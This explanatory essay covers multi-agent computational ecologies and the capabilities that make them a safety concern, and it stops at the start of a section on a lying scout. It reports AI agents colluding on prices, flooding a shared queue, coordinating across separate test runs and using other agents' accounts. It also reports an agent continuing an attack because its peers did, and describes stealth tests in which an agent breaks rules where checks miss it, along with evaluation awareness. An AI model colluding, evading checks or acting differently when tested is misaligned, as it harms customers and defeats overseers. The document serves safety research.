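# Which capabilities make multi-agent computational ecosystems a safety concern

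## What a computational ecology is and when it concerns safety

A computational ecology is a population of programs that share resources, react to one another and have no central controller. Some writers call this a "computational ecosystem". The idea took shape in the 1980s, as offices and laboratories joined their computers into networks that seldom had a central scheduler. *The Ecology of Computation* (Huberman, 1988) collected articles that drew on ecology, game theory, economics and evolutionary biology to study such networks.

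*The Ecology of Computation*, a short magazine article by Huberman that shares its title with the book, explains the idea by contrasting closed and open systems. In a closed system, one scheduler has complete information about the machine and decides which program runs when. An open system has no such scheduler, so each program chooses which resources to use, based on information that is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent or out of date. Huberman's example was the office network of the day, where running programs moved between workstations, printers and servers as needed, without advance information about which machines were free. Suppose a program sends its work to a server because it was idle two seconds ago. Ten other programs may have done the same at the same moment, making that server slower than the other machines.

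*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) defines an ecosystem more generally as any set of evolving, interacting entities that operate within a framework of rules. The entities can be animals, businesses or programs. Programs that adapt only to a fixed outside test evolve but don't form an ecosystem, because they don't interact, and the test never becomes subtler than its designer made it. When programs adapt to one another, each is part of the others' environment, so the pressures on them change as they evolve.

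Miller and Drexler's simplest case was a tournament that Robert Axelrod ran among programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Axelrod also simulated a population in which a program's points determined how many copies of it entered the next generation. Where unconditional cooperators are common, programs that exploit them multiply. The exploiters then wipe out the cooperators they depend on, and a program called TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, drives them to extinction. A strategy's success can therefore reverse when the other programs in the population change, even though the scoring rules stay the same. Miller and Drexler asked whether anyone could be confident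 in the stability or direction of a larger system of this kind, and answered only that it depends on the forces and feedback in the system.

The companion chapter, *Markets and Computation* (1988), states that the first programs to trade in a computational market would have to be much simpler than human traders. In recent work, the members of the population are usually language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called scaffolding, which gives the model a goal in ordinary language and describes the tools it may use, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is done or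 a limit is reached. An agent's memory is a store of notes or files that the scaffolding can retrieve later. Agents also use a tool to message other agents, and the replies come back as input.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a system in which a lead agent divides a research question among subordinate agents that work in parallel. One agent's error can pass to the others, and agents that share a model may all fail in the same way. Because the lead agent directs the others, the system is not an ecology by itself. It becomes part of one when it shares a market, a network or a file store with agents under someone else's control. Miller and Drexler expected this mixture, which they described as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade."

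### Malfunction, misuse and loss of control

Much of the trouble in a computational ecology is malfunction. Queues build up, programs crash, and agents with a common goal interfere with each other. Researchers have modelled this sort of contention for resources since the 1980s. People can also misuse an ecology. If a thief rents a hundred agents to try stolen passwords, the agents do exactly what he intends, and the remedy is security and policing.

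AI safety also covers cases where a group of agents pursues a goal its operators did not set, and the operators cannot easily stop it. This can happen without any faulty component and without anyone wanting it. Bengio and colleagues call the extreme form loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. A group that its operators shut down after a few days of problems falls far short of loss of control, but it may have used the same capabilities.

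The 2026 report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, along with invented citations and faulty code, because all are failures to do what a developer or user intended. This grouping is defensible, but it combines risks that respond to capability in opposite ways. Greater capability often fixes an ordinary malfunction, since a better program will detect the queue and go elsewhere, but it makes a group that is already pursuing the wrong goal harder to stop.

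### A bidding program that gains abilities

One example can illustrate four terms that recur in this field. Suppose a small firm runs a program that buys computing time. Every night, the owners of idle machines offer processor time for sale, the program bids, and the firm's jobs run on whatever time it wins. *Markets and Computation* sketched a similar market, in which owners charged programs for storage and processor time. The first version of the firm's program follows a fixed rule. It raises its bid one penny at a time until it wins or reaches its limit.

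The program's capability is what it can do when it tries, under good conditions. At first it can do very little. Then the firm adds a language model, and the program can read the sellers' notices and tell a real shortage from a faulty price feed. A later version can buy computing time cheaply at midnight and resell it in the morning rush, which involves the auction, the firm's contract and its job schedule. A still later version can spend the profit on a server, open a second account and pay other programs to bid on its behalf. The program can now interpret its circumstances, plan across domains and recruit resources, and the firm saw each step as a way to save money.

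Propensity is what the program tends to do when left to choose. Two versions may be equally able to open a second account, but only one may ever do so when its instructions are only about cheap computing. A tester can measure the capability by telling the program to open the account and seeing whether it succeeds. Measuring the propensity means giving the program an ordinary night's work during which it could open the account, and seeing whether it does. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as a matter of propensity. They call a system misaligned if it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

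Access means the tools, permissions, money and network connections that the program actually has. Some papers call these affordances. A version capable of running a whole business can't do so if the only action it can take is to name a price. Bengio and colleagues divide access into the channels through which a system can affect the world and its authorisation to take particular actions. They also add criticality, the importance of whatever the system is connected to. The bidding program becomes a more serious concern, even with the same code, if the firm moves it from buying spare overnight capacity to buying electricity for a regional grid.

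Capability and access often grow together, so they are easily confused. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranks agents on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the first level, the model has no control. It might print a summary of the market, for example, and leave a person to place the bid. At the second, the model chooses between bidding and waiting. At the third, it also chooses details such as the seller and the price. At the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop, and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that the risk to people grows as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the fifth level. The scale measures how much control the owner has handed over, not how well the model uses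 it. A weak model at the fifth level may only produce code that fails to run, while a strong model at the fourth can do considerable harm with the functions it already has.

A threshold is a stated level at which the danger changes in kind or new safeguards become compulsory. The firm might decide that once the program can open and fund an account unaided in one trial out of ten, a person must approve every payment. A threshold can also be set for the group, for instance on the share of a night's capacity held by programs that trade only with one another. AI companies tie safeguards to such levels in their published safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to set these levels for loss of control. They add that even with agreed levels, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed one, and capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand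 well.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities

Most lists of worrying capabilities come from people who had to decide what to test before a company trains or releases a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, contains an early one. It concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its table lists nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The paper also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Because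 the rule assumes the worst about the model's propensity, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to release it.

Several entries describe the abilities that the bidding program picked up. Situational awareness includes distinguishing between training, testing and real use, and knowing who has administrative access. Long-horizon planning covers making plans with many dependent steps, within and across domains, and adapting them to obstacles or adversaries. Self-proliferation includes earning money, buying cloud computing with it and running many other AI systems.

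The 2026 report's table is shorter and lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. It omits cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, political strategy and AI development, and adds theory of mind (the ability to infer what people believe and want) and oversight evasion. Much of the difference arises because Shevlane and colleagues also wanted to cover deliberate misuse. Both lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, and Bengio and colleagues state that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, and what level of them, loss of control would require.

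Neither table has a separate row for coordination between agents. Shevlane and colleagues mention collusion with other AI systems, but as a behaviour for alignment tests to look for, which makes it a propensity rather than a capability. They also left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they granted that these might matter. Leaving them out keeps the list manageable for a single model, but agents in a population find one another by reading and writing messages.

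*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names three conditions that any dangerous agent must meet, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means having preferences, as a chess program does when it favours winning over losing. A language model trained only to predict human text lacks goal-directedness, but further training usually adds some, and scaffolding that writes a goal into the input can too. Affordances are the actions open to the agent. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances.

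The abilities of the bidding program, with coordination added, fit these schemes roughly as follows.

| Ability | Nearest entry in Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Nearest entry in Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Condition it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting circumstances | Situational awareness | Situational awareness, theory of mind | Intelligence |
| Planning across domains | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | Intelligence, in the service of a goal |
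| Recruiting resources | Self-proliferation, persuasion | Autonomous replication, persuasion | Affordances, which it enlarges |
| Coordinating | None of its own | Delegation, within agentic capabilities | All of them, across several agents |

Recruitment takes intelligence and produces more affordances, so an agent that can recruit does not stay within the access its owner first gave it. Confining a system also restricts it less than it appears to, because a system on an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who talk to it, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

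They claimed that an AI system needs all three conditions to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. This claim supports their proposal for an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They argue for the claim from definitions and examples rather than experiments. It is plausible for a single system but less secure for a population because, as they warn, narrow agents that are each too limited to escape human control alone might collude if their skills complement one another. They also note that a user could turn a system without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Shevlane and colleagues similarly observed in 2023 that a model can sometimes get a missing capability from its user, hired workers or other AI systems.

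In the market for computing time, one bidding program may plan well but have no way to pay, while another has a payment account but follows a fixed rule and accepts requests from other programs. A tester who examines them separately will find that neither meets all the conditions. If the first can message the second, the tester has to examine the two together, because as a pair they may meet them all.

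## How ecologies of simple programs fail

Programs without any of these abilities can still fail badly as a group. In Huberman's example of the server that was idle two seconds ago, the load can swing back and forth between machines even though each program follows a sensible rule. He and his colleague Tad Hogg described this behaviour mathematically in a chapter of the 1988 book. In their model, the swings occur without learning, planning or malice, so it gives a baseline for judging what more capable programs add.

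### Two servers and old information

Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model for a large population of programs that choose between two resources, such as two servers:

df/dt = α(ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t))

- f(t) is the fraction of programs that use the first server at time t. The rest use the second.
- α is the rate at which a program reconsiders its choice. Each program does so at random moments, on average α times per unit of time.
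- τ is the delay. A program that chooses now sees how busy the servers were τ ago.
- ρ is the probability that a program prefers the first server when it reconsiders.

The right-hand side is the net flow towards the first server. Among the programs that reconsider, a share ρ picks the first server, and a share f was already using it.

The probability ρ depends on what each server offers. G₁(f) is the payoff from the first server when a fraction f of the programs uses it, and G₂(1 − f) is the payoff from the second. Programs see these payoffs with a random error, whose standard deviation is σ. This gives

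ρ(f) = ½[1 + erf((G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f)) / 2σ)]

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. If the first server is better by much more than σ, ρ is close to 1.

Without delay or error, the population settles where both servers offer the same benefit, so no program gains by switching. Error moves the population towards an equal split between the servers. Delay can prevent it from settling.

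To find out when, suppose the system is almost at its balance point, and let u be the small difference between f and its balanced value. Let −β be the slope of ρ at that point. If the first server is one percentage point too full, the chance that a program picks it falls by β points. The equation then becomes

du/dt = −α[u(t) + βu(t − τ)]

A disturbance that changes over time as e^(λt) satisfies this equation if λ + α + αβe^(−λτ) = 0. It dies out if the real part of λ is negative and grows if it is positive. On the boundary λ equals iω, a steady oscillation with frequency ω. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives cos ωτ = −1/β and ω = αβ sin ωτ. If β is below 1, the first condition has no solution, so no delay, however long, makes the system unstable. If β is above 1, oscillation begins at

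τ = arccos(−1/β) / (α√(β² − 1))

With α = 1 and β = 2, the threshold is about 1.21. A program reconsiders once per unit of time on average, so the load starts to swing once information is about 1.2 decision intervals old. Each swing takes about 3.6 units of time, three times the delay. By the time the programs learn that the first server is full, many have already left it, and more keep leaving.

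The three quantities in this threshold describe how often programs reconsider, how strongly they respond and how old their information is, not how clever they are. Measuring the load more accurately even makes matters worse. Youssefmir and Huberman ran simulations with α = 1, an error of σ = 0.25 and the payoffs G₁(f) = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂(f) = 7 − 3f, which give a β of about 3.4 and a threshold of about 0.57. If the error doubles to 0.5, β falls to about 1.6 and the threshold rises to about 1.8. The less accurate programs can therefore tolerate information about three times as old, because their mistakes spread them out, although they divide the work somewhat less well. Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam (2003), in *Efficiency through disinformation*, studied a similar two-server problem and considered servers that deliberately give out false information about their state.

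### Chaos, bursts and long-lived bad states

In one of Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, the shortest delay was 5 time units, almost nine times the threshold, and the load at first fluctuated chaotically. It settled because the programs could also change strategy, a remedy that Hogg and Huberman (1991) proposed in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*. Each strategy used information of a different age, from 5 to 45 units old, and programs moved towards the strategies whose users were earning the most. At the start, 99% of the programs used the same strategy. As their strategies became more varied, they stopped reacting to the same information at the same time, and the fluctuations died away.

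This cure has a flaw, which appeared when 5,000 programs were simulated individually instead of being averaged in equations. Long calm periods alternated with sudden bursts of activity. When the load is steady, every strategy earns the same, so the mix of strategies drifts at random. Eventually the mix can no longer keep the load steady. The swings return, some strategies earn more than others, and the population moves back to a stable mix. In a smaller simulation with three strategies, faster switching produced shorter but more frequent bursts. No outside shock or faulty program caused the bursts in either simulation.

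A population can also get stuck. Some resources become more useful as more programs use them, as a server might if it already holds the files that everyone needs. The programs may then stay on an inferior server because none of them gains by leaving first. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that small disturbances do not dislodge it although a better arrangement exists. *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies* (Ceccatto and Huberman, 1989) uses methods from thermodynamics to show that these states last so long that they are effectively stable, and that the rare jumps to the best arrangement happen extremely fast. An operator would see a long quiet period and then an abrupt change, with little warning.

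Delay can also make a safeguard destabilising. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that gain by breaking a rule and an institution that punishes them according to an out-of-date count of offenders. Without delay, the share of offenders settles to a steady level. It starts to oscillate when the delay reaches π/(2Cx(1 − x)p′), where x is the share of offenders at the balance point, C is the cost of punishment and p′ is how steeply the probability of punishment rises with the number of offenders. A shorter delay is therefore enough to cause oscillation when the institution reacts more sharply to the count.

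Itkin then simulated 240 agents of three designs. Agents with a fixed policy never produced large swings. Agents that reacted at once to the latest signal were completely stable without delay, but 96% of their runs had large swings once the delay reached 8 steps. Agents that learned from past punishment coped better with delay, with large swings in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, but only about 42% of their runs were stable with no delay. Reacting quickly to stale information caused the most instability, and it takes very little ability. These percentages come from a stylised simulation in a preprint by a single researcher, so they can't be assumed to hold for real institutions.

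### Tierra

The programs in these models change their choices but never their code. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which the code itself changed. He wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. Tierra gave each program a share of processor time, introduced random errors into the code, and deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray gave the programs no task or score. A variant spread if it left more copies than its neighbours.

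Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One was only 45 instructions long and had lost its copying routine, so it reproduced by running a neighbour's. Programs found a routine by searching the surrounding memory for a short pattern that marked its start, and the search could end inside another program. Each program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run code anywhere. Mutation and copying were enough to produce parasites that exploited this permission, without any planning. Hosts that resisted parasites then spread, followed by hyperparasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite captured the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself.

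The programs stayed inside Tierra. They ran on a virtual machine, software that imitates a processor, and would have been meaningless data on an ordinary computer without it. Ray gave the virtual machine its own set of 32 instructions, which could move numbers, search memory, reserve space and copy code, but could not open a file or send a message over a network. A mutation could only turn one of these instructions into another, so no series of mutations could create an operation that Ray had left out.

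A flaw in the virtual machine might in principle have let the programs escape. But they had no model of the machine they ran on, or of anything beyond it, so they could find a flaw only by accident. A first step towards escape would also have brought no extra copies by itself, so the variant that took it would have had no advantage. Mutation and selection lack the foresight that lets someone take several unrewarding steps in order to break out.

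### Narrow programs in real markets

Failures of this kind have done real harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September. According to the executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15% before recovering.

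The regulators traced the episode to a program that a large investor was using to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to passages quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This rule is based on the assumption that high volume is a sign of plenty of buyers, which is reasonable on an ordinary day.

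Few traders that afternoon were buying contracts to keep. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position only briefly, began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, as FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone required the selling program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute. The program was reacting to information that was old, as in the two-server model, and also misleading, because almost none of that trading had taken contracts off the market.

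The regulators found that the fall in the E-Mini ended after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. None of the programs tried to get around the pause, and the price steadied when trading resumed.

Their account of the cause did not convince everyone in the industry, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, whose headline suggested that the "hot potato" trading might be a red herring. The dispute is over how much of the crash one selling program and the trading around it can explain. On either view, very fast programs with narrow rules were trading with one another when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

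Collusion can be stable and harder to notice than a crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how profitable each action is in each situation. After every round, the program adjusts its estimate for the action it just took in that situation towards the profit it made plus the estimated value of the situation it is now in. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

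The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they had no way to communicate. If one program undercut the other, both charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high one. This made undercutting unprofitable, which kept the price high. Calvano and colleagues found the same result when they varied costs, demand, the number of sellers and the amount of uncertainty. A Q-learning program works from a table of numbers and has no concept of a cartel or a customer, but these programs learned to punish price cuts, as members of a human cartel threaten to do.

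Calvano and colleagues used a simulated market, so their results show that such programs can learn to collude, but not how often sellers' programs do so in practice. Collusion would harm customers just as much whether or not any program understood what it was doing.

### The same failures with capable models

Language-model agents can draw on far more information than a table of prices, and many of them could explain the two-server problem if asked, but they have still failed in similar ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other means to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every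 20,500 requests.

Asking often makes sense for a single agent, because an agent that asks less often is less likely to ask when a place is free. When all the agents do this, their requests use up the bandwidth. Anthropic classes this as a failure of conformity. Agents that share a model and face the same situation tend to find the same answer, so one agent's poor decision is likely to be everyone's. Researchers call this correlated failure, and it removes the variety that steadied the load in Hogg and Huberman's model. Anthropic acknowledges that agents from different companies, with different histories, would probably vary more.

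A failure like the job queue's has already happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that programs collecting training data for language models downloaded so much from small code-hosting websites that they knocked some offline. The overload was accidental, but it resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately floods a site with requests.

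Other resources can run down over time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) put four language-model agents in charge of homes or businesses that produced surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. All four drew on one shared reserve. Each agent had a private goal of keeping its own supply going and no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents drew the reserve down below the level the environment could sustain. This reduced their later supply and so went against their own longer-term goal, although a more restrained policy was available.

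It is less clear whether greater sophistication makes such failures worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents, each running a small language model, repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve from one to six of them at once. Each agent saw how many had tried in recent rounds, and its model forecast the next number. In the more elaborate populations, agents ran different models, adjusted how far they trusted the forecast, and could form groups. These populations overloaded the resource more than the simplest population did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less when it could serve more. At a capacity of one, the group-forming population overloaded the resource in about 91.5% of rounds, but its agents that tended to trust their forecasts still won about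 84% of the time.

Agents in the simplest population decided by flipping a coin that Johnson had weighted with the true ratio of capacity to population. A good coordinator would want exactly that information, so the population's success does not show that simple agents do better when left to work things out. Code outside the language models also handled the learning and grouping, and "sophistication" here refers mainly to that code. Tests with larger models are nonetheless consistent with the claim in Johnson's title. He cites one with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the more capable models did worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple baselines. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence of how the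 newest agents would do.

Anthropic's pricing experiment is closer to the work of Calvano and colleagues. Between three and eight agents sold in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and customers prefer the cheapest. The agents all had the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. Any seller in this position can win customers by charging slightly less, so competition should push the price down to cost. With a private channel, however, the agents began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The language models could propose high prices to each other directly, whereas the Q-learning programs had to discover their value by trial and error.

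When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because honest competitors with equal costs should also end up at the same price, close to what they pay wholesale. A price far above wholesale would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report how far above wholesale the price settled. The version with the private channel provides much stronger evidence because the agents wrote their agreement down.

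### What general abilities would have to add

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules as one possible remedy for the flooded queue. The agents in the pricing game also agreed on rules, using their private channel, at customers' expense. Better coordination would therefore fix some of these failures and worsen others, depending on whether the agents' goals are compatible with those of the people affected.

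These failures were also limited because the programs did nothing to prevent people from stopping or correcting them. An overloaded server stays overloaded only until someone changes the rule or adds capacity. Tierra's parasites ended when Ray switched off the machine. The selling program of May 2010 could only wait out a five-second pause. A regulator that finds two Q-learning programs colluding can change the rules of the market or order the sellers to replace the programs. The failures can still do serious harm before anyone intervenes, since a crash can ruin an investor in minutes.

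Such a failure would become a problem of control only if an agent kept pursuing its goal after someone blocked the usual way to it. A selling program with that ability might respond to the pause by looking for another exchange or splitting its orders among several accounts. The agent would also have to act outside the setting its owner had in mind. The agents in the job queue did this to a small extent when they wrote new programs to get around their low chance of a place, but those programs only sent more requests to the same queue. A more capable agent might look for the password of the person who runs the queue, or rent a machine elsewhere and do the work there. It would first have to understand that the queue is software that someone administers, and that other machines exist.

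## Interpreting circumstances

Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for an agent's understanding of its circumstances, including what it is, where it is running, who else is present and how others judge its work. Its instructions may mention none of this, so the agent has to infer much of it.

Definitions of situational awareness differ in how much they require. *Taken out of context* (2023), an early study, counts a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, in testing or in real use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the ability more practically, as being able to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Under that definition, an agent must use the details it notices.

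### From traces to a changed plan

Cognitive scientists usually describe situational awareness as a loop of perception, comprehension and projection, according to the survey *AI Awareness* (2025). Suppose an agent installs a required program update on a server, then checks later and finds that the old version is back.

A conventional installation script handles trouble with a list of cases. It copies a missing file, tries three more times if the server doesn't answer, and installs the right version if the wrong one is running. When a colleague who needs the old version keeps restoring it, only the last case applies, so the script reinstalls the new version each time. Its programmer wrote no case for a colleague who needs the old version, so the script responds as it would if a faulty disk had caused the problem.

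A language-model agent can perceive its circumstances by collecting traces. It can query the server to find out which programs are running, when each file changed and which account changed it, and the scaffolding returns the answers as text. Comprehension means matching these traces to a known kind of situation. If the old version returns exactly sixty seconds after every installation, a script is probably responsible rather than a person. An account named u2 suggests that there is a u1 and perhaps a u3. Projection means predicting what would happen next, in this case that another installation would last only a minute. The agent can then drop its first plan and leave a message for whoever owns u2, ask its user what to do, or shut down the other script. Situational awareness lets the agent recognize these three options, and its propensities determine which one it takes.

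Much of the knowledge behind comprehension comes from training. *Taken out of context* points out that the training data of language models include academic papers, code and social-media posts about how developers train and test such models. It examined whether a model can act on such knowledge by training models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then testing whether the models behaved as described, for instance by replying in a foreign language. Another survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), reports that models could pass after training on the description alone, with no examples of the behaviour. An agent may therefore recognise a published test that it has never taken, and know how it works.

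### Other agents and unassigned resources

Each program in the two-server model detected the others only as load on a machine. An agent that reads text can identify individuals, guess their goals and use what they leave behind.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on copies of Mythos 5, a model in Anthropic's Claude family. The copies used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, although the runs were supposed to be independent. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a code-hosting site. To do this, an agent has to recognise that the text in a repository comes from another agent, and that it could use an account it did not create. A program with a fixed list of cases would have needed a programmer to list the accounts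 in advance.

An agent that notices its peers can also use their behaviour to decide how to act. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent cited its peers' attacks as a reason to continue.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also warns that agents in the same place may all misread their situation together. Many agents inside a company may work in a single code repository, and many more visit the same popular websites. If something there leads one agent to act against its users' wishes, it could lead hundreds to do so at once. In the job queue, failures were correlated because agents running the same model chose the same action. Here the agents would share a mistaken belief, and a person watching any one of them might see only consistent, well-argued behaviour. Anderson bases his argument on a handful of incidents and calls some of his claims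 about them speculative.

### Tests of situational awareness

Rudolf Laine and colleagues published an early large test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and combines question answering with instruction-following tasks. One category asks whether a short piece of text comes from an evaluation or from real use. *AI Awareness* reports that, on this and similar tests, models such as Claude 3 Opus did far better than guessing or always giving the most common answer. Those models are now more than two years old. A more lasting weakness of the format is that answering a question about a situation is easier than noticing, during other work, that the question arises.

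Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses eleven challenges in which the agent has to act. In one, called Max Tokens, a setting in the agent's own configuration severely limits how much text it can produce at a time, but its task requires longer output. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. Many of the challenges similarly require the agent to realise that it can give itself an option it did not have at the start.

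A second set of challenges tests stealth, the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. In one, the agent answers customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, and a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the agent has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is unlikely to be caught. Google DeepMind tests stealth together with situational awareness because it argues that a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled people to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

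Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges in November 2025. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported success rates of almost 100% on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. The new model was inconsistent on the other awareness challenges, and its stealth had barely changed. The different parts of situational awareness therefore seem to develop separately. A model can become almost perfectly reliable at finding and changing its own settings while remaining erratic at other parts, so an overall score is a poor guide to what it will notice next.

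### Telling a test from real use

There are dedicated measures of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when tested. An early sign of this awareness came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted a piece of text to see whether it was paying attention.

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to count its remarks about being tested in its chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collects several earlier counts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being under evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models can learn to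 reason this way without developers intending it. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about tests and scoring emerged from training that aimed only at better performance.

The 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, describe the same tendency. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that remarks about evaluation were significantly more frequent than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for chain-of-thought reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model.

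These counts are only a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Li and colleagues note that models without a chain of thought mention tests in fewer than 1% of runs, yet do not obviously behave as though they were unaware.

To test whether models can recognize evaluations, Li and colleagues assembled 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured a model's performance. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation, so four out of five gave 0.8. Because some wordings work well for one model and badly for another, the researchers chose the questions separately for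 each model from a pool of 20.

The result, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real session, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across twelve models, the values ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these values as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

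Some of this skill was recognizing a writing style. Six models each judged sessions produced by all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. Which model wrote a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. Li and colleagues devised a partial correction, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 comes from uncorrected scores.

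The models also weighed the same clues differently. On GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often gave more weight to the practical task than to explicit signs of an evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive. Evaluation awareness is a judgement from mixed evidence, so two capable models can reach opposite conclusions about the same session.

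### One lying scout

The tests described so far concern one model and the people or software that check its work. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments put agents among other agents, where one agent may have to judge whether another is honest.

In the first, a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions per episode, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported to it on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. The researchers never told the model that any scout might be unreliable.

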